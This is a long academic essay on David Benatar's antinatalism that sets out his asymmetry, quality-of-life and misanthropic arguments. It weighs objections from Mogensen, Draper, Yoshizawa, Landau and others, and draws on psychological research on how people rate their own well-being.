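# David Benatar's antinatalism and the value of humanity's future

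## David Benatar's work and what he claims

David Benatar is a South African philosopher who argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He is the best-known academic defender of antinatalism, the view that it is morally wrong to bring new people, or new sentient beings, into existence. He is an emeritus professor at the University of Cape Town and, according to Psyche's *David Benatar* page, a visiting professor at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics.

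Benatar first argued for antinatalism in 1997, in "Why It Is Better Never to Come into Existence", an article for the *American Philosophical Quarterly*. The article already contains most of his later position: an asymmetry between pain and pleasure, a low estimate of the quality of human life, distrust of what people report about their own lives, and a preference for gradual human extinction. He expanded it into a book, *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). According to the abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for the book, coming into existence is always a serious harm, procreation is always wrong, it is wrong not to abort foetuses in the earlier stages of gestation, and it would be better if humanity died out because nobody created new people.

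In *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with the philosopher David Wasserman, Benatar added an argument based on the harm that humans do. *The Human Predicament* (2017) covers death, suicide and the meaning of life. He has answered his critics at length and conceded very little. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply, he wrote that none of the criticisms he was discussing had caused him to revise his views. His latest book, *Very Practical Ethics* (2024), deals with everyday moral questions, but in 2025 he returned to antinatalism in response to a bombing in California.

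### What antinatalism is and what people take it for

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs and left a manifesto that cited antinatalism, among other views. Much of the press took antinatalism to be the motive. Benatar replied in "On Being Misinterpreted", an essay for The Philosophical Salon. Bartkus had also called himself a pro-mortalist, or someone in favour of death, and Benatar pointed out that this view is much more clearly connected with killing. Benatar is not a pro-mortalist. He thinks that death is a serious harm and that killing people violates their right to decide for themselves when continued life has become the worse option.

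Antinatalism is a claim about procreation, and people can hold it for different reasons. Hallich and Hauskeller (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on Benatar, distinguish ecological antinatalism, which is based on each new person's environmental footprint, from compassionate antinatalism, which is based on what the new person will suffer. They place Benatar in the compassionate group. Accusing him of hating people is therefore odd, since his main objection to procreation is that it harms the child. He also makes what he calls a misanthropic argument, which is that we should create no more people because of the damage humans cause, but this does not justify harming people who already exist.

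Benatar does not want the state to stop people from having children. He thinks people should have a legal right to do some things that are morally wrong, and he compares reproductive freedom with free speech, which allows people to say things they ought not to say. So even his claim about early abortion, which goes much further than most defences of abortion, concerns what a pregnant woman should choose and gives nobody else the authority to choose for her.

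Benatar denies being a utilitarian of any kind, though journalists often describe him as one, and says his arguments presuppose no particular ethical theory. Utilitarians judge actions by their overall consequences. Negative utilitarianism, under which only avoiding bad consequences matters, does lead to antinatalism, because a child who is never conceived never suffers.

### Lives worth starting and lives worth continuing

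Almost everybody objects that if life is so bad, Benatar ought to recommend suicide. John Q (2021) raised this objection in *The case for being born*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, after reading a magazine profile of Benatar. He was unconvinced by the answer he found implied in the profile, that suicide is painful in itself and hurts other people. The objection would be fair if Benatar had no other answer, but his main answer starts from the phrase "a life worth living", which he thinks confuses two questions.

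Benatar distinguishes between whether a life is worth starting and whether a life already under way is worth continuing. Before conception, he argues, nobody has an interest in existing, so no interest of the child's counts against sparing it the harms of life. A person who already exists does have such an interest, usually a very strong one, and it takes a great deal of suffering to outweigh it. Benatar gives the example of a missing limb. Hardly anyone would say that a person without an arm should die for that reason, but it is much less strange to say that one should not knowingly create a person who will lack an arm.

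Benatar claims that starting a life is a harm unless the life is perfect, although lives far below perfection can be well worth continuing. Brooke Alan Trisel objected that this uses two inconsistent standards. Benatar replied with an analogy to marking essays, in which an examiner can grade everything out of a hundred and still set one threshold for a pass and another for a first-class mark.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky has argued that so few people kill themselves that life is probably not so bad. Benatar replies that evolution has given people a strong aversion to suicide, and that people who overrate their lives will want to go on living even when it is no longer in their interest. This is plausible, but it only weakens Smilansky's evidence. It doesn't support Benatar's own view, because the will to live would be strong whether or not he were right about the quality of life.

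Smilansky also argued that creating a child is a reasonable risk because suicide is almost always available as a way out. Benatar calls this callous. Somebody in unbearable pain who considers suicide must still face ceasing to exist, and must think of a family whose members each have attachments of their own. A child who is never conceived faces no such choice. Benatar grants that suicide is justified and rational more often than most people think, but he denies that antinatalism makes it the better option for most people most of the time.

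### The Human Predicament

In *The Human Predicament*, Benatar tries to explain what the harm of death consists of for people who already exist. He told Ohlin (2017), the philosophy editor at Oxford University Press in the United States, that, in short, "life is bad but that death is too."

Benatar argues that life is bad partly because it lacks cosmic meaning. He allows that people can find meaning on a human scale, for instance by mattering to a family or a community, but he thinks their lives have no effect on the universe at large and serve no purpose in it. Hardship would be easier to make sense of, he thinks, if they did. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz agrees that there is no cosmic meaning but, as Hallich and Hauskeller report, sees no reason to regret the absence of something nobody could have had. Benatar has faced a similar objection about pain, that human beings could not get by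 without some of it, and he answered that this is itself a terrible feature of sentient life. He could say the same about meaning. Whether readers find that persuasive probably depends on whether they think it is fair to judge a life against an impossible ideal.

Benatar gives two reasons why death is bad for the person who dies. The familiar one is that it deprives them of the good things the rest of their life would have contained. This is awkward for a pessimist, because on this account someone with only agony ahead would lose nothing by dying. Benatar therefore adds that death annihilates the person, permanently ending their memories, attachments, beliefs and point of view. He thinks this is bad even when death is the lesser of two evils, and observes that people still mourn someone who dies after long and hopeless suffering.

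He also borrows a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Her "Limbo Man" can live straight through to his death, or spend some years in a coma and then resume his life where he left off. He has the same experiences either way. If it makes sense for him to choose the coma just to delay his death, then death must be bad for some reason besides the goods it takes away.

Death is therefore no cure for a bad life. It can stop the suffering, but it cannot supply the missing meaning, and it destroys the person. Ema Sullivan-Bissett wrote in a 2018 review of the book that partial solutions can be appropriate, which seems right. A drug that relieves one of two symptoms is still worth having if the side effects are tolerable, so a good deal depends on how bad it is for the person to be destroyed.

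### Does the pessimism make death good after all?

The most persistent objection to this combination of views is that someone who thinks life is so bad cannot consistently think death is bad too. In *Better No Longer to Be* (2012), McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's premises lead to pro-mortalism, here the view that suicide is always or almost always preferable to going on living. Their argument relied in part on a defence of the ancient philosopher Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. This was easy for Benatar to answer, because if his view implies pro-mortalism only when combined with the Epicurean view, it does not imply it alone. And if Epicurus was right, killing people does not harm them, which is as much a problem for everyone else as for antinatalists.

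Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, grants both of Benatar's reasons for thinking death bad and argues, without relying on Epicurus, that death is still good overall for most people. Leak picks a moment in somebody's life, adds up the good and bad that the rest of that life would contain, and compares the total with death, which scores zero. Dying at that moment is a loss if the total is +100 and a relief if it is −100. Benatar holds that even the best lives are very poor, and that unfulfilled desire and failure outweigh fulfilled desire and success. The total should therefore be negative for almost everybody.

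Cheerfulness could improve the sum a little, since Benatar accepts that thinking well of one's life makes it somewhat better. If the rest of a person's life is worth −20, for example, 30 points of cheerfulness would raise it to +10. Leak thinks this could make continued life worthwhile only for people in their prime who are unusually free from harm and whose remaining lives would otherwise be slightly bad, and even then only barely. Leak is assessing the value of death to the person who dies and leaves open what anyone ought to do, so the grief of those left behind remains a reason against suicide.

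Benatar's best reply, I think one can say on his behalf without strain, is already in his analogy about marking.

When Benatar calls a life "very bad", he means that it falls far short of the best conceivable life. Such a life can still have more good than bad ahead of it. He made this point in 2012, saying that people can overrate a life that is still good enough to continue. He added that the worst of a life may come in its last years, in which case a person can reasonably go on living now and decide later whether to continue.

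The reply is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the passages in which Benatar says that the bad in life exceeds the good. And if a great many people have a positive balance ahead of them, the poor quality of their lives no longer shows by itself that it was wrong to start them, so his argument has to rely more on his asymmetry.

Benatar could instead put more weight on annihilation, so that death would be worse than even a life with a negative balance. Leak doubts that annihilation is bad enough for this, and cites a variation on Limbo Man in which the alternative to the coma is an ordinary life with slightly more good in it. The ordinary life is the prudent choice, although death comes sooner. The argument has force because everybody dies, so suicide changes only the date of annihilation. Benatar would need to show that delaying it has great value.

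### Reception, and why the view matters

Benatar's readership spread beyond philosophy departments fairly early. Peter Singer discussed *Better Never to Have Been* in The New York Times in June 2010. In 2014, Nic Pizzolatto named the book as an influence on his television series *True Detective*, whose detective Rust Cohle voices a similar pessimism. The New Yorker published Joshua Rothman's profile of Benatar, "The Case for Not Being Born", on 27 November 2017. The Ethics Centre's *Anti-natalism* retells an anecdote from the profile in which a pregnant colleague presses Benatar to say whether he is happy about her news. "I am happy," he says. "For you." Sam Harris interviewed Benatar on the *Waking Up* podcast the week after the profile appeared, and Benatar debated Jordan Peterson on *The Renegade Report* in January 2018.

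Benatar's antinatalism matters most for longtermism, the view that improving the far future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Longtermists commonly hold that one of the worst things about extinction is that it would prevent future good lives. If no life is worth starting, as Benatar claims, the absence of those lives is no loss, and a long human future would harm a very large number of people by creating them.

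Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. People who hold these views will find Benatar's conclusions familiar, but he does not start from negative utilitarianism, so he may persuade people who would never accept it.

Benatar makes three arguments for antinatalism, based on quite different kinds of evidence. The asymmetry argument holds that absent pain is good even if nobody enjoys its absence, while absent pleasure is not bad unless its absence deprives somebody. It rests on moral judgements about cases. The quality-of-life argument holds that even the best human lives are very bad and that people overrate their lives. Benatar supports it with psychological findings about how people rate their lives. The misanthropic argument rests on the record of what humans do to one another, to animals and to the environment. It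 would still apply if every human life were a pleasure to the person living it.

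## The asymmetry of pain and pleasure: evidence from moral judgements

Benatar's asymmetry argument uses four claims. Hardly anybody disputes the first two, that the presence of pain is bad and the presence of pleasure is good. The other two are that the absence of pain is good and that the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. Pain and pleasure are his examples of harms and benefits in general, so readers who think other things matter too, such as achievement or friendship, can include them.

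To see what the claims imply, compare a world in which some person, X, exists with a world in which X never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar compares the two cells in each row. In the row for pain, never existing is better, because the absence of pain is better than its presence. Less intuitively, he denies that existing is better in the row for pleasure. X's pleasures would be good for X, but if X never exists, nobody is deprived of them, so their absence is no worse than their presence. Never existing is therefore better than existing in one respect and worse in none, which Benatar takes to make it better overall. Since every actual life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

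In the right-hand column, Benatar uses "good" to mean better than the pain X would have had, and "not bad" to mean not worse than the pleasure X would have had. He agrees that an experience nobody has is neither good nor bad in itself. He bases both judgements on the interests of the person who would otherwise exist, so he doesn't have to suppose that X exists in some other form and benefits from the absence of pain. He also isn't claiming that the world as a whole would be better without X.

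One objection to Benatar's asymmetry is that absent pleasure has a value of zero, so any pleasure at all is better than its absence. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, reports a version of this objection from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Benatar replies that a zero misrepresents his claim that absent pleasure is "not worse", and he illustrates the point with two people called Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill but cannot recover quickly. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives Sick no advantage over Healthy, who has no use for it. Skott Brill objected that quick recovery is good only as a means to something else, while pleasure is good in itself. Benatar answered that the two cases are alike in the relevant way, because neither absence deprives anybody. Whether this is true of absent pleasure is the point in dispute, and Benatar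 accepts that the analogy need only illustrate an asymmetry he has to establish in some other way.

Once absent pleasure counts as no worse for those who never exist, the amount of pleasure in a life does not affect whether the life is a harm. The size of the harm still matters, because the interests of parents and others might outweigh a small one. Benatar therefore calls the asymmetry argument by itself "insufficient to yield the anti-natalist conclusion" and relies on his quality-of-life argument to show how great the harm is. Erik Magnusson, in *How to Reject Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, concludes that the case for antinatalism rests entirely on the quality-of-life argument. That seems too strong, because the asymmetry would make Benatar's task much easier. If it holds, he need only show that lives contain a great deal of harm, not that the good in them fails to make up for it.

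### The four judgements

Benatar regards the asymmetry as a fundamental moral truth, and suspects that most people accept it until they see what it implies. He therefore also argues that it best explains four judgements they already make. According to Yoshizawa (2022), in *Reconstructing David Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, this argument is the only positive support Benatar offers for the asymmetry, and the rest of his case shows only that it is consistent.

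The best-known judgement Benatar cites is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that we have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones. Benatar explains this by arguing that the misery would be bad and its absence better, while the happiness would be good but its absence no worse. People also find it strange to have a child for the child's own benefit, but not to avoid having one because it would suffer. Parents can regret, for the child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child, having failed to conceive it. And we are sad about people suffering on a distant island, but not about the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited one.

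Benatar illustrates the last of these with "shmersons", imaginary beings who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. No shmersons exist, and it would be bizarre to think the universe is worse for lacking their enjoyment. He concludes that pleasure is good for whoever has it, which is different from it being good that there are beings to have it.

David Spurrett doubted that the judgements are as common as Benatar thinks, since many religious people and nationalists believe in a duty to have children. Benatar replied, fairly, that these people have children for the sake of God or the nation, whereas he is talking about duties based on the interests of the child. Spurrett also pointed out that people do speak of having a child for the child's sake. Benatar answered that people also address the dead in eulogies, and that both habits are strange. It is a little convenient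 for him to dismiss a common way of speaking as strange, since his evidence is supposed to be what people ordinarily think.

### Other explanations of the same judgements

Thaddeus Metz accepts the procreation asymmetry but explains it by the simpler principle that people may start a life if, and only if, it would be worth continuing. Benatar replied in 2012 that this restates the judgement without explaining it, and his side of the exchange is the stronger. Strictly speaking, the principle doesn't even restate the judgement, because something permissible may also be required, which leaves room for a duty to create happy people. Metz also needs further principles for regret and for the reasons people give before a birth, and he doesn't explain the judgement about the uninhabited island.

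Rivka Weinberg's explanation is harder to dismiss. She argues that only people who exist at some time have interests, and that our obligations are to people who do or will exist. A couple who create a miserable child set back somebody's interests, while a couple who decline to create a happy child set back nobody's. Benatar objects that Weinberg considers only what happens when people breach the supposed duties. Fulfilling a duty to create a happy child would produce somebody whose interests had been advanced, while fulfilling the duty not to create a miserable child would produce nobody. Judged by those outcomes, the case for creating happy people looks stronger than the case against creating miserable ones, so Weinberg needs a reason to consider only the breaches.

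A natural candidate is the principle that a wrong needs a victim. When we ask whether an act was wrong, we often ask who could complain about it, and a child who is never conceived cannot. David Boonin considered a similar idea, and Benatar called it question-begging because it gives no reason to look at the results of failing in a duty instead of the results of fulfilling it. Benatar also pointed out that a principle about wrongdoing cannot explain judgements that are not about duties. This is a good point, but Weinberg doesn't need one principle to explain every judgement. Benatar's objection to her concerns only duties and the reasons people give before a birth. If the principle about victims explains the judgements about duties, the only judgement left for Benatar is that it is strange to have a child for the child's own benefit, which is one of the judgements Spurrett disputed.

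Elizabeth Harman proposed that we have strong reasons not to cause suffering and much weaker reasons to cause good experiences. Draper finds this unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why we have a much stronger reason to give an existing person several more decades of happiness than to create someone who will enjoy several decades of it. Benatar can explain this, since only the existing person stands to lose anything. He also warns that giving priority to avoiding harm would lead to antinatalism by another route, because every life contains harm.

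Even if the asymmetry explains the four judgements best, a reader might prefer to give up one or two of them. Weinberg suggested that the implications of Benatar's view may be more counterintuitive than the judgements are intuitive. Muusavi's student dissertation, *How not to reject Benatar's asymmetry argument*, sets out Benatar's answer to this kind of objection. Benatar argues that evolution has given people a strong bias in favour of procreation, so they should distrust their intuition that it is harmless. The same bias could also distort his own evidence, which consists of intuitions about procreation too. But he has some reason to put more trust in the judgement that we have no duty to create happy children, since evolution would hardly favour that belief.

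### Parts of lives and whole lives

The four judgements are about whole lives. People think they should not create a child whose life would be miserable, but they don't think they should avoid creating one who would sometimes have toothache. But Benatar's table compares particular pains and pleasures. Yoshizawa (2021), in *A Dilemma for Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, argues that Benatar can't move from judgements about whole lives to claims about particular pains and pleasures without losing either his evidence or his conclusion.

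Benatar reaches his conclusion by comparing each pain and each pleasure with its absence, and only then assessing the life. Every pain then counts against the life and no pleasure counts in its favour, so even happy lives are harmful. But this implies that we have a duty not to create happy people. It also implies that a couple who never conceived a happy child should be relieved for its sake, and that we should be pleased that the island is uninhabited. These are not the judgements that Benatar set out to explain, since people generally think that creating a happy child is optional and have no feelings either way about the island.

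Benatar could first assess a life by weighing the good in it against the bad, as people ordinarily do, and then apply the asymmetry to the result. The absence of a miserable life would be better than that bad life, while the absence of a happy life would be no worse than that good life. This would explain all four judgements without making happy lives harmful, so there would be no general case against having children.

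Yoshizawa credits Benatar with suggesting a possible reply, that ordinary people think about procreation imprecisely and a hypothesis can explain how they tend to think without fitting every case. Yoshizawa answers that this might be enough if there were no rival explanation, but the version about whole lives fits at least as well. When Tim Bayne proposed something similar, Benatar objected that Bayne was restating the procreation asymmetry and that Benatar's own explanation went deeper. Neither objection works against Yoshizawa, who keeps Benatar's asymmetry and changes only the order of the steps.

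Benatar would do better to look for cases in which people consider the parts of a life separately. A couple might know, for example, that any child of theirs would have one agonizing year in an otherwise happy life. They would naturally mention that year as a reason against having the child, and less naturally mention the other years as a reason in favour. This is some evidence for Benatar's way of counting. But most people would add that the good years make it all right to have the child, and on his way of counting the good years can't do that.

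Yoshizawa's objection is therefore more serious than Metz's or Weinberg's. Even if Benatar is right that there is an asymmetry, he may still lack evidence for the version he needs. The objection also weakens his warning about giving priority to avoiding harm. If that priority applies to lives as wholes, it rules out creating miserable lives but makes creating happy ones optional.

### Does the conclusion follow?

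If the asymmetry does hold for particular pains and pleasures, never existing is better than existing in one respect and worse in none. Most of Benatar's critics have accepted that never existing would then be better overall, but Mogensen (2021) denies this in *Do not go gentle*. The inference requires the Decomposition Principle, according to which a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing.

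"Neutral" can't mean zero here, so this isn't the simple arithmetic it sounds like. Benatar considers two painless, pleasant lives both neutral compared with never existing, even if one is more pleasant than the other. If that meant they were exactly as good as never existing, they would have to be equally good, and they plainly aren't. "Neutral" must therefore mean something looser, that a life is neither better nor worse than never existing, but not exactly as good either. The philosopher John Broome has shown, for the parallel case of adding people to a population, that this looser neutrality can cancel out something bad. He took this as a reason to doubt that adding people is neutral, whereas Mogensen takes it as a reason to give up the Decomposition Principle.

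Mogensen's example concerns a possible person called Davina, who would live through two periods. The numbers give her welfare in each.

- Davina never exists.
- She has a mild life, (1, 1), with no suffering in it.
- She has a mixed life, (5, −1), with a blissful period followed by some minor suffering.

Benatar's reasoning implies that the mixed life is worse for Davina than never existing, because the −1 counts against it and the 5 does not count in its favour. But he also says that a life without suffering is neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between it and never existing. So never existing is not better than the mild life.

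The mixed life seems better than the mild one. Davina gains 4 in the first period and loses 2 in the second, so her total rises from 2 to 4. If never existing were better than the mixed life, and the mixed life is better than the mild one, then never existing would be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies. So never existing is not better than the mixed life, and coming into existence does not harm Davina, even though she will suffer.

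If Benatar gave up his claim about painless lives and said that never existing is better than the mild life too, his table would not support him, because the mild life contains no harm. Replying that real lives are never painless would not help either, because Mogensen needs the mild life only as a standard of comparison.

Benatar is most likely to reject the claim that the mixed life is better than the mild one. According to Draper, he has already conceded, in discussing population ethics, that any life without pain or other evil is better than any life with some. That view is very hard to accept. It makes a life of (1,000, −1) worse than a life of (1, 1), so one bad headache would make a long and joyful life worse than a barely pleasant one. The view is also awkward for the asymmetry itself. Davina exists in both lives, so the mild life deprives her of pleasure, and by Benatar's own account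 the absence of that pleasure is bad.

Benatar might say that we can reasonably balance pleasure against pain for people who already exist, but not when deciding what lives to create. He raises this possibility in his reply to Weinberg. But the ranking of the same two lives would then reverse once Davina existed. Her parents should prefer the mild life for her before conceiving her, yet she could sensibly prefer the mixed one as soon as she was old enough to have a view.

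Benatar's remaining option is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Few philosophers are willing to do so, and he would lose an advantage of his view, which, as Draper explains, avoids intransitive rankings in population ethics.

Draper argues that never existing can be better in one respect and worse in none without being better overall. In Draper's example, Jane Doe would have an exceptionally good life with some pain in it. Her pain would be bad whether or not she ever exists, but her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. The standards for comparing the two outcomes therefore depend on which is actual. If Jane exists, her pleasure counts, and her life is much better than never existing. If she never exists, only the pain counts, and never existing is better. Draper sees no reason to privilege either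 set of standards and concludes that the two outcomes are incomparable. If Jane's life would be miserable, never existing is better by both sets of standards, so the account preserves the procreation asymmetry.

Benatar could reply that we should use only the standards that apply in both cases. Jane's pain counts in both cases and her pleasure does not, so never existing would be better. Draper prefers to treat the standards equally because this fits the common-sense view that a life with far more good than bad is not worse than never existing. But Benatar disputes that view, so he can fairly object that Draper is assuming it. Mogensen's argument is stronger in this respect because it uses Benatar's own claim about painless lives against him.

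Draper's view also has a drawback. Derek Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who has a child now and gives it a bad start in life, when she could have waited and had a different, happier child. Many people think she should have waited. Draper can say only that waiting would have made for a better world, not that it would have been better for anyone, since the two outcomes are incomparable in that respect. Benatar can easily call the girl's choice wrong, although he would also think it wrong to have the happier child.

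These objections apply only to lives in which the good makes up for the bad. A life of (1, −5) is worse than the mild life, so Mogensen's argument does not apply to it, and on Draper's view it is worse than never existing by either set of standards. The strength of the remaining case against procreation therefore depends on how many human lives have too little good to make up for the bad, and Benatar thinks that people are poor judges of whether a life is like that, even their own.

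## How bad lives are and how much harm people do: evidence from psychology and history

Most people say that their lives are good, so Benatar has to explain why nearly all of them are mistaken. He argues that optimism, adaptation and comparison with others inflate these reports. He then argues that lives judged without these distortions go badly, whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desire or a list of objective goods. He needs this second argument because, as he accepts in *No life is good*, an essay for Philosophy Press, people could exaggerate the quality of their lives and still have good ones.

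### Optimism, adaptation and comparison

The psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang used the name "Pollyanna principle" for people's tendency to favour the pleasant over the unpleasant in memory, language and thought. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones, are too optimistic about the future, and mostly think their lives are better than average. Trisel objected that psychologists rely heavily on American undergraduates as subjects, and that some research had cast doubt on whether the bias exists outside the West. Benatar replied that Matlin and Stang had found the same pattern among children and mill workers, and that the studies Trisel cited dealt only with expectations about the future.

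In a 2011 experiment, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. They then told the volunteers how common each misfortune was and asked again. Most revised their estimates more when the news was better than expected than when it was worse. Other psychologists have since argued that this method can produce the same pattern in people with no bias. Even if the result holds, it concerns how people estimate risks rather than how they judge their lives.

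Adaptation is the tendency of people's reported well-being to recover after a misfortune, even a permanent one. Benatar's usual example is somebody who loses the use of their legs. In the classic study, from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents, 22 lottery winners and 22 people who were neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, the lottery winners at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82.

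Brickman and his colleagues interviewed each person only once, so their study can't show that accident victims become as happy as they were before, though writers often cite it for that. The victims were clearly less happy than the comparison group, but they were surprisingly still above the middle of the scale. In 2007 Richard Lucas used better data, from a German survey repeated every year with the same people. He followed 679 of them for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found that their life satisfaction dropped and recovered very little.

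This evidence raises problems for both Benatar and optimists. If people don't adapt to disability, their reports of well-being reflect their circumstances better than Benatar supposes, but disability also does them more lasting harm than optimists would like. People who do adapt may have learned to live well in a new situation. Their reports of renewed happiness are mistaken only if something besides how they feel makes their lives worse.

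People also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they tend to overlook whatever is bad for everyone. Few people feel unlucky that they will die before they are 120, for example. Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, sees a tension between comparison and adaptation. Lottery winners become better off than other people, so if people rate their lives by comparison, the winners' ratings should stay high. Adaptation, however, is supposed to bring those ratings back down. Benatar could answer that winners start comparing themselves with richer people, but he would need evidence that they do.

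### What a bias in the reports can show

Suppose optimism adds two points to everyone's rating of their life on a scale from 0 to 10. A life rated 8 is then really a 6, and one rated 5 is really a 3. To conclude that both lives are bad, we would have to know how large the bias is and where on the scale a life stops being good, and the psychological research Benatar cites doesn't establish either.

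Landau argues that the bias is generally mild. He quotes Shelley Taylor, a psychologist whose work Benatar relies on, who found that optimistic expectations have "relative, if not absolute, accuracy". If so, a person who calls their life excellent probably has a good one. Landau also points out that the research concerns how people judge themselves, so he thinks we can still trust our judgements of others. The bias may still affect those judgements, since much of what we know about other people's lives is what they tell us. But we can often see for ourselves whether somebody is healthy, has friends and likes their work.

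Smilansky noted that people report more happiness in the countries where we would expect them to be happier. Benatar replied that people everywhere might be exaggerating their happiness, but from different starting points. He is right that the pattern is compatible with a universal illusion, but it is equally compatible with a small error or none.

Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, draws a more modest conclusion from much the same research. He thinks we should take seriously the possibility that many people are in no position to judge their own lives, let alone the lives of children they haven't had. If they can judge, many lives may turn out to be much more mixed than people think. The evidence of bias seems to me to support little more than this. It gives prospective parents a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't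 justify Benatar in being confident that the lives are bad.

### What people say about their lives and their days

Psychologists measure whether life is good in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on the question. Ed and Carol Diener reported in 1996 that average well-being was above the neutral point in 86% of the 43 countries for which they had national surveys. Questions about life as a whole are the most exposed to the biases Benatar describes, because people have to remember, summarize and compare to answer them. One widely used questionnaire, which Marsh reprints, includes a question about whether people would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over, but someone who would change a great deal might still be very glad to have lived.

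People rely less on memory when asked about yesterday. In 2024 Gallup asked about 145,000 adults in 144 countries how they had felt the day before. About 73% said they had felt enjoyment during a lot of the day, while 39% had felt worry and 32% physical pain. A person could say yes to all three, so the figures don't show which feeling prevailed.

Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues came closer to measuring that. They asked about 1,000 American women to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each, and counted an episode as unpleasant if the strongest feeling in it was negative. Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the women spent about 19% of their time in unpleasant episodes, and that roughly half got through the day without any, while a small minority did most of the suffering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that even the best lives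 contain more pain than pleasure. But the method counts an hour of agony as no worse than an hour of irritation, and people in agony are unlikely to take part in such a survey.

The least positive results come from asking people what they would skip. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes research by Matthew Killingsworth, Lisa Stewart and Joshua Greene, who asked people whether they would jump to the end of what they were doing if it had no bad consequences. On average, people would have skipped about 40% of their day. But someone may skip a train journey because the destination is better, without finding the journey worse than nothing. When the researchers accounted for the length and intensity of experiences, the bad ones cancelled out only about 58% of the good.

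None of these methods is free of bias, and none samples the last weeks of life properly. Still, the methods that rely least on memory and comparison suggest that most people's ordinary days are more good than bad. If distortions in memory and comparison were hiding how bad life is, the results from these methods should support Benatar's view.

### Judging lives by pleasure and pain

Benatar thinks people forget how much of life they spend tired, hungry, bored, anxious, too hot or too cold. He also thinks that pain by its nature tends to be stronger and longer-lasting than pleasure. An injury can happen in a second and last a lifetime, while nothing comparably good happens so fast and lasts so long. Chronic pain is common, but "there is no such thing as chronic pleasure". In the Farsight interview *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, he adds that most people would refuse an hour of the worst pain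 imaginable even in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure.

Most people probably would refuse the bargain. But few days contain an hour of the worst pain, and Benatar himself says that people willingly accept lesser pains for greater pleasures. Landau imagines a woman called Anna, whose life contains many strong pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. She would also refuse the bargain, yet her life is far more pleasant than painful. The bargain shows that the worst lives are worse than the best are good. That is a reason to worry about who will have the worst lives, but it doesn't show how good or bad an ordinary life is.

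Chronic pain is widespread. Trisel cited a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary-care patients had had persistent pain in the previous year, and found it reassuring that the other 78% had not. Benatar replied that the risk over a lifetime must be much higher. As for chronic pleasure, he concedes to Farsight that some people have chronic satisfaction, which weakens his case more than he allows. Landau thinks that people with good lives have a pleasant background feeling most of the time, and the philosopher David DeGrazia observes that people can feel fine while slightly hungry or cold, because they don't much care. If feeling fine counts as a good experience, people have a lot of it to weigh against the discomforts on Benatar's list.

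### Judging lives by desires

Benatar's case is weaker if welfare consists in getting what one wants. He argues that many desires go unfulfilled, and that most of the others take time and effort to fulfil and then give way to new ones. A person who eats, for example, is soon hungry again. Landau responds by citing Marsh's remark that billions of people want to see their families, talk to friends and eat good meals, and do these things every day.

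Counting desires is in any case a poor way to measure them, because some matter much more than others. Thomas Edison is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before he built a good battery. Even if each failure frustrated a desire, the one success was what he cared about. DeGrazia makes the same point about raising a family or having a decent career. Fulfilling one such desire can make up for any number of minor frustrations, such as missing a bus.

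### Judging lives by a standard beyond the human

Some philosophers think a good life also needs objective goods such as knowledge, achievement, friendship and an appreciation of beauty. Many people seem to have these, but Benatar says that is only because we judge by what humans can manage. He argues that we know a tiny fraction of what there is to know, and that eighty years of life, some of them frail, is far worse than several thousand years of youthful vigour.

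DeGrazia replies that a list of goods must take account of the kind of creature it is for. Human beings are sociable, make plans and enjoy beauty, so friendship, achievement and art are good for them. He doubts that we could understand value from the point of view of the universe, or that it would be a suitable way to judge a human life if we could.

Benatar responds to this by imagining a species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose members live with a lot of pain and a few pleasures. An optimist among them might say, correctly, that a creature with a much better life would no longer be one of them, but this would not comfort them. Benatar concludes that a life can be bad even if it is as good as any member of the species could have.

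The example is a good one, but it supports less than Benatar wants. The *infortunati* are in pain, so we can see that their lives are bad without comparing them with gods. A person need not suffer from lacking omniscience, and it is much less clear that lacking it makes their life bad. Landau gives the example of Warren Buffett, who isn't poor even though he is closer to owning nothing than to owning everything on Earth. DeGrazia's objection therefore survives in a weaker form. Suffering still counts against a human life even if it is part of being human, but a good life isn't bad merely because a better one is possible.

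### The contented slave

DeGrazia also thinks that people's gladness to be alive is evidence that their lives are good. In his view, valuing your life and projects helps make them valuable for you. People can still be wrong about how well their lives are going, but we would need a compelling explanation of the mistake to conclude that nearly everyone is wrong.

Benatar asks us to imagine someone genetically engineering a slave who suffers great hardship but is happy to be a slave. He told Farsight that if endorsing one's life were enough, it would be acceptable to keep breeding such slaves. Most people would be appalled by this. He could extend the comparison to us, since he believes evolution did something similar by favouring optimists, who were more likely to survive and have children.

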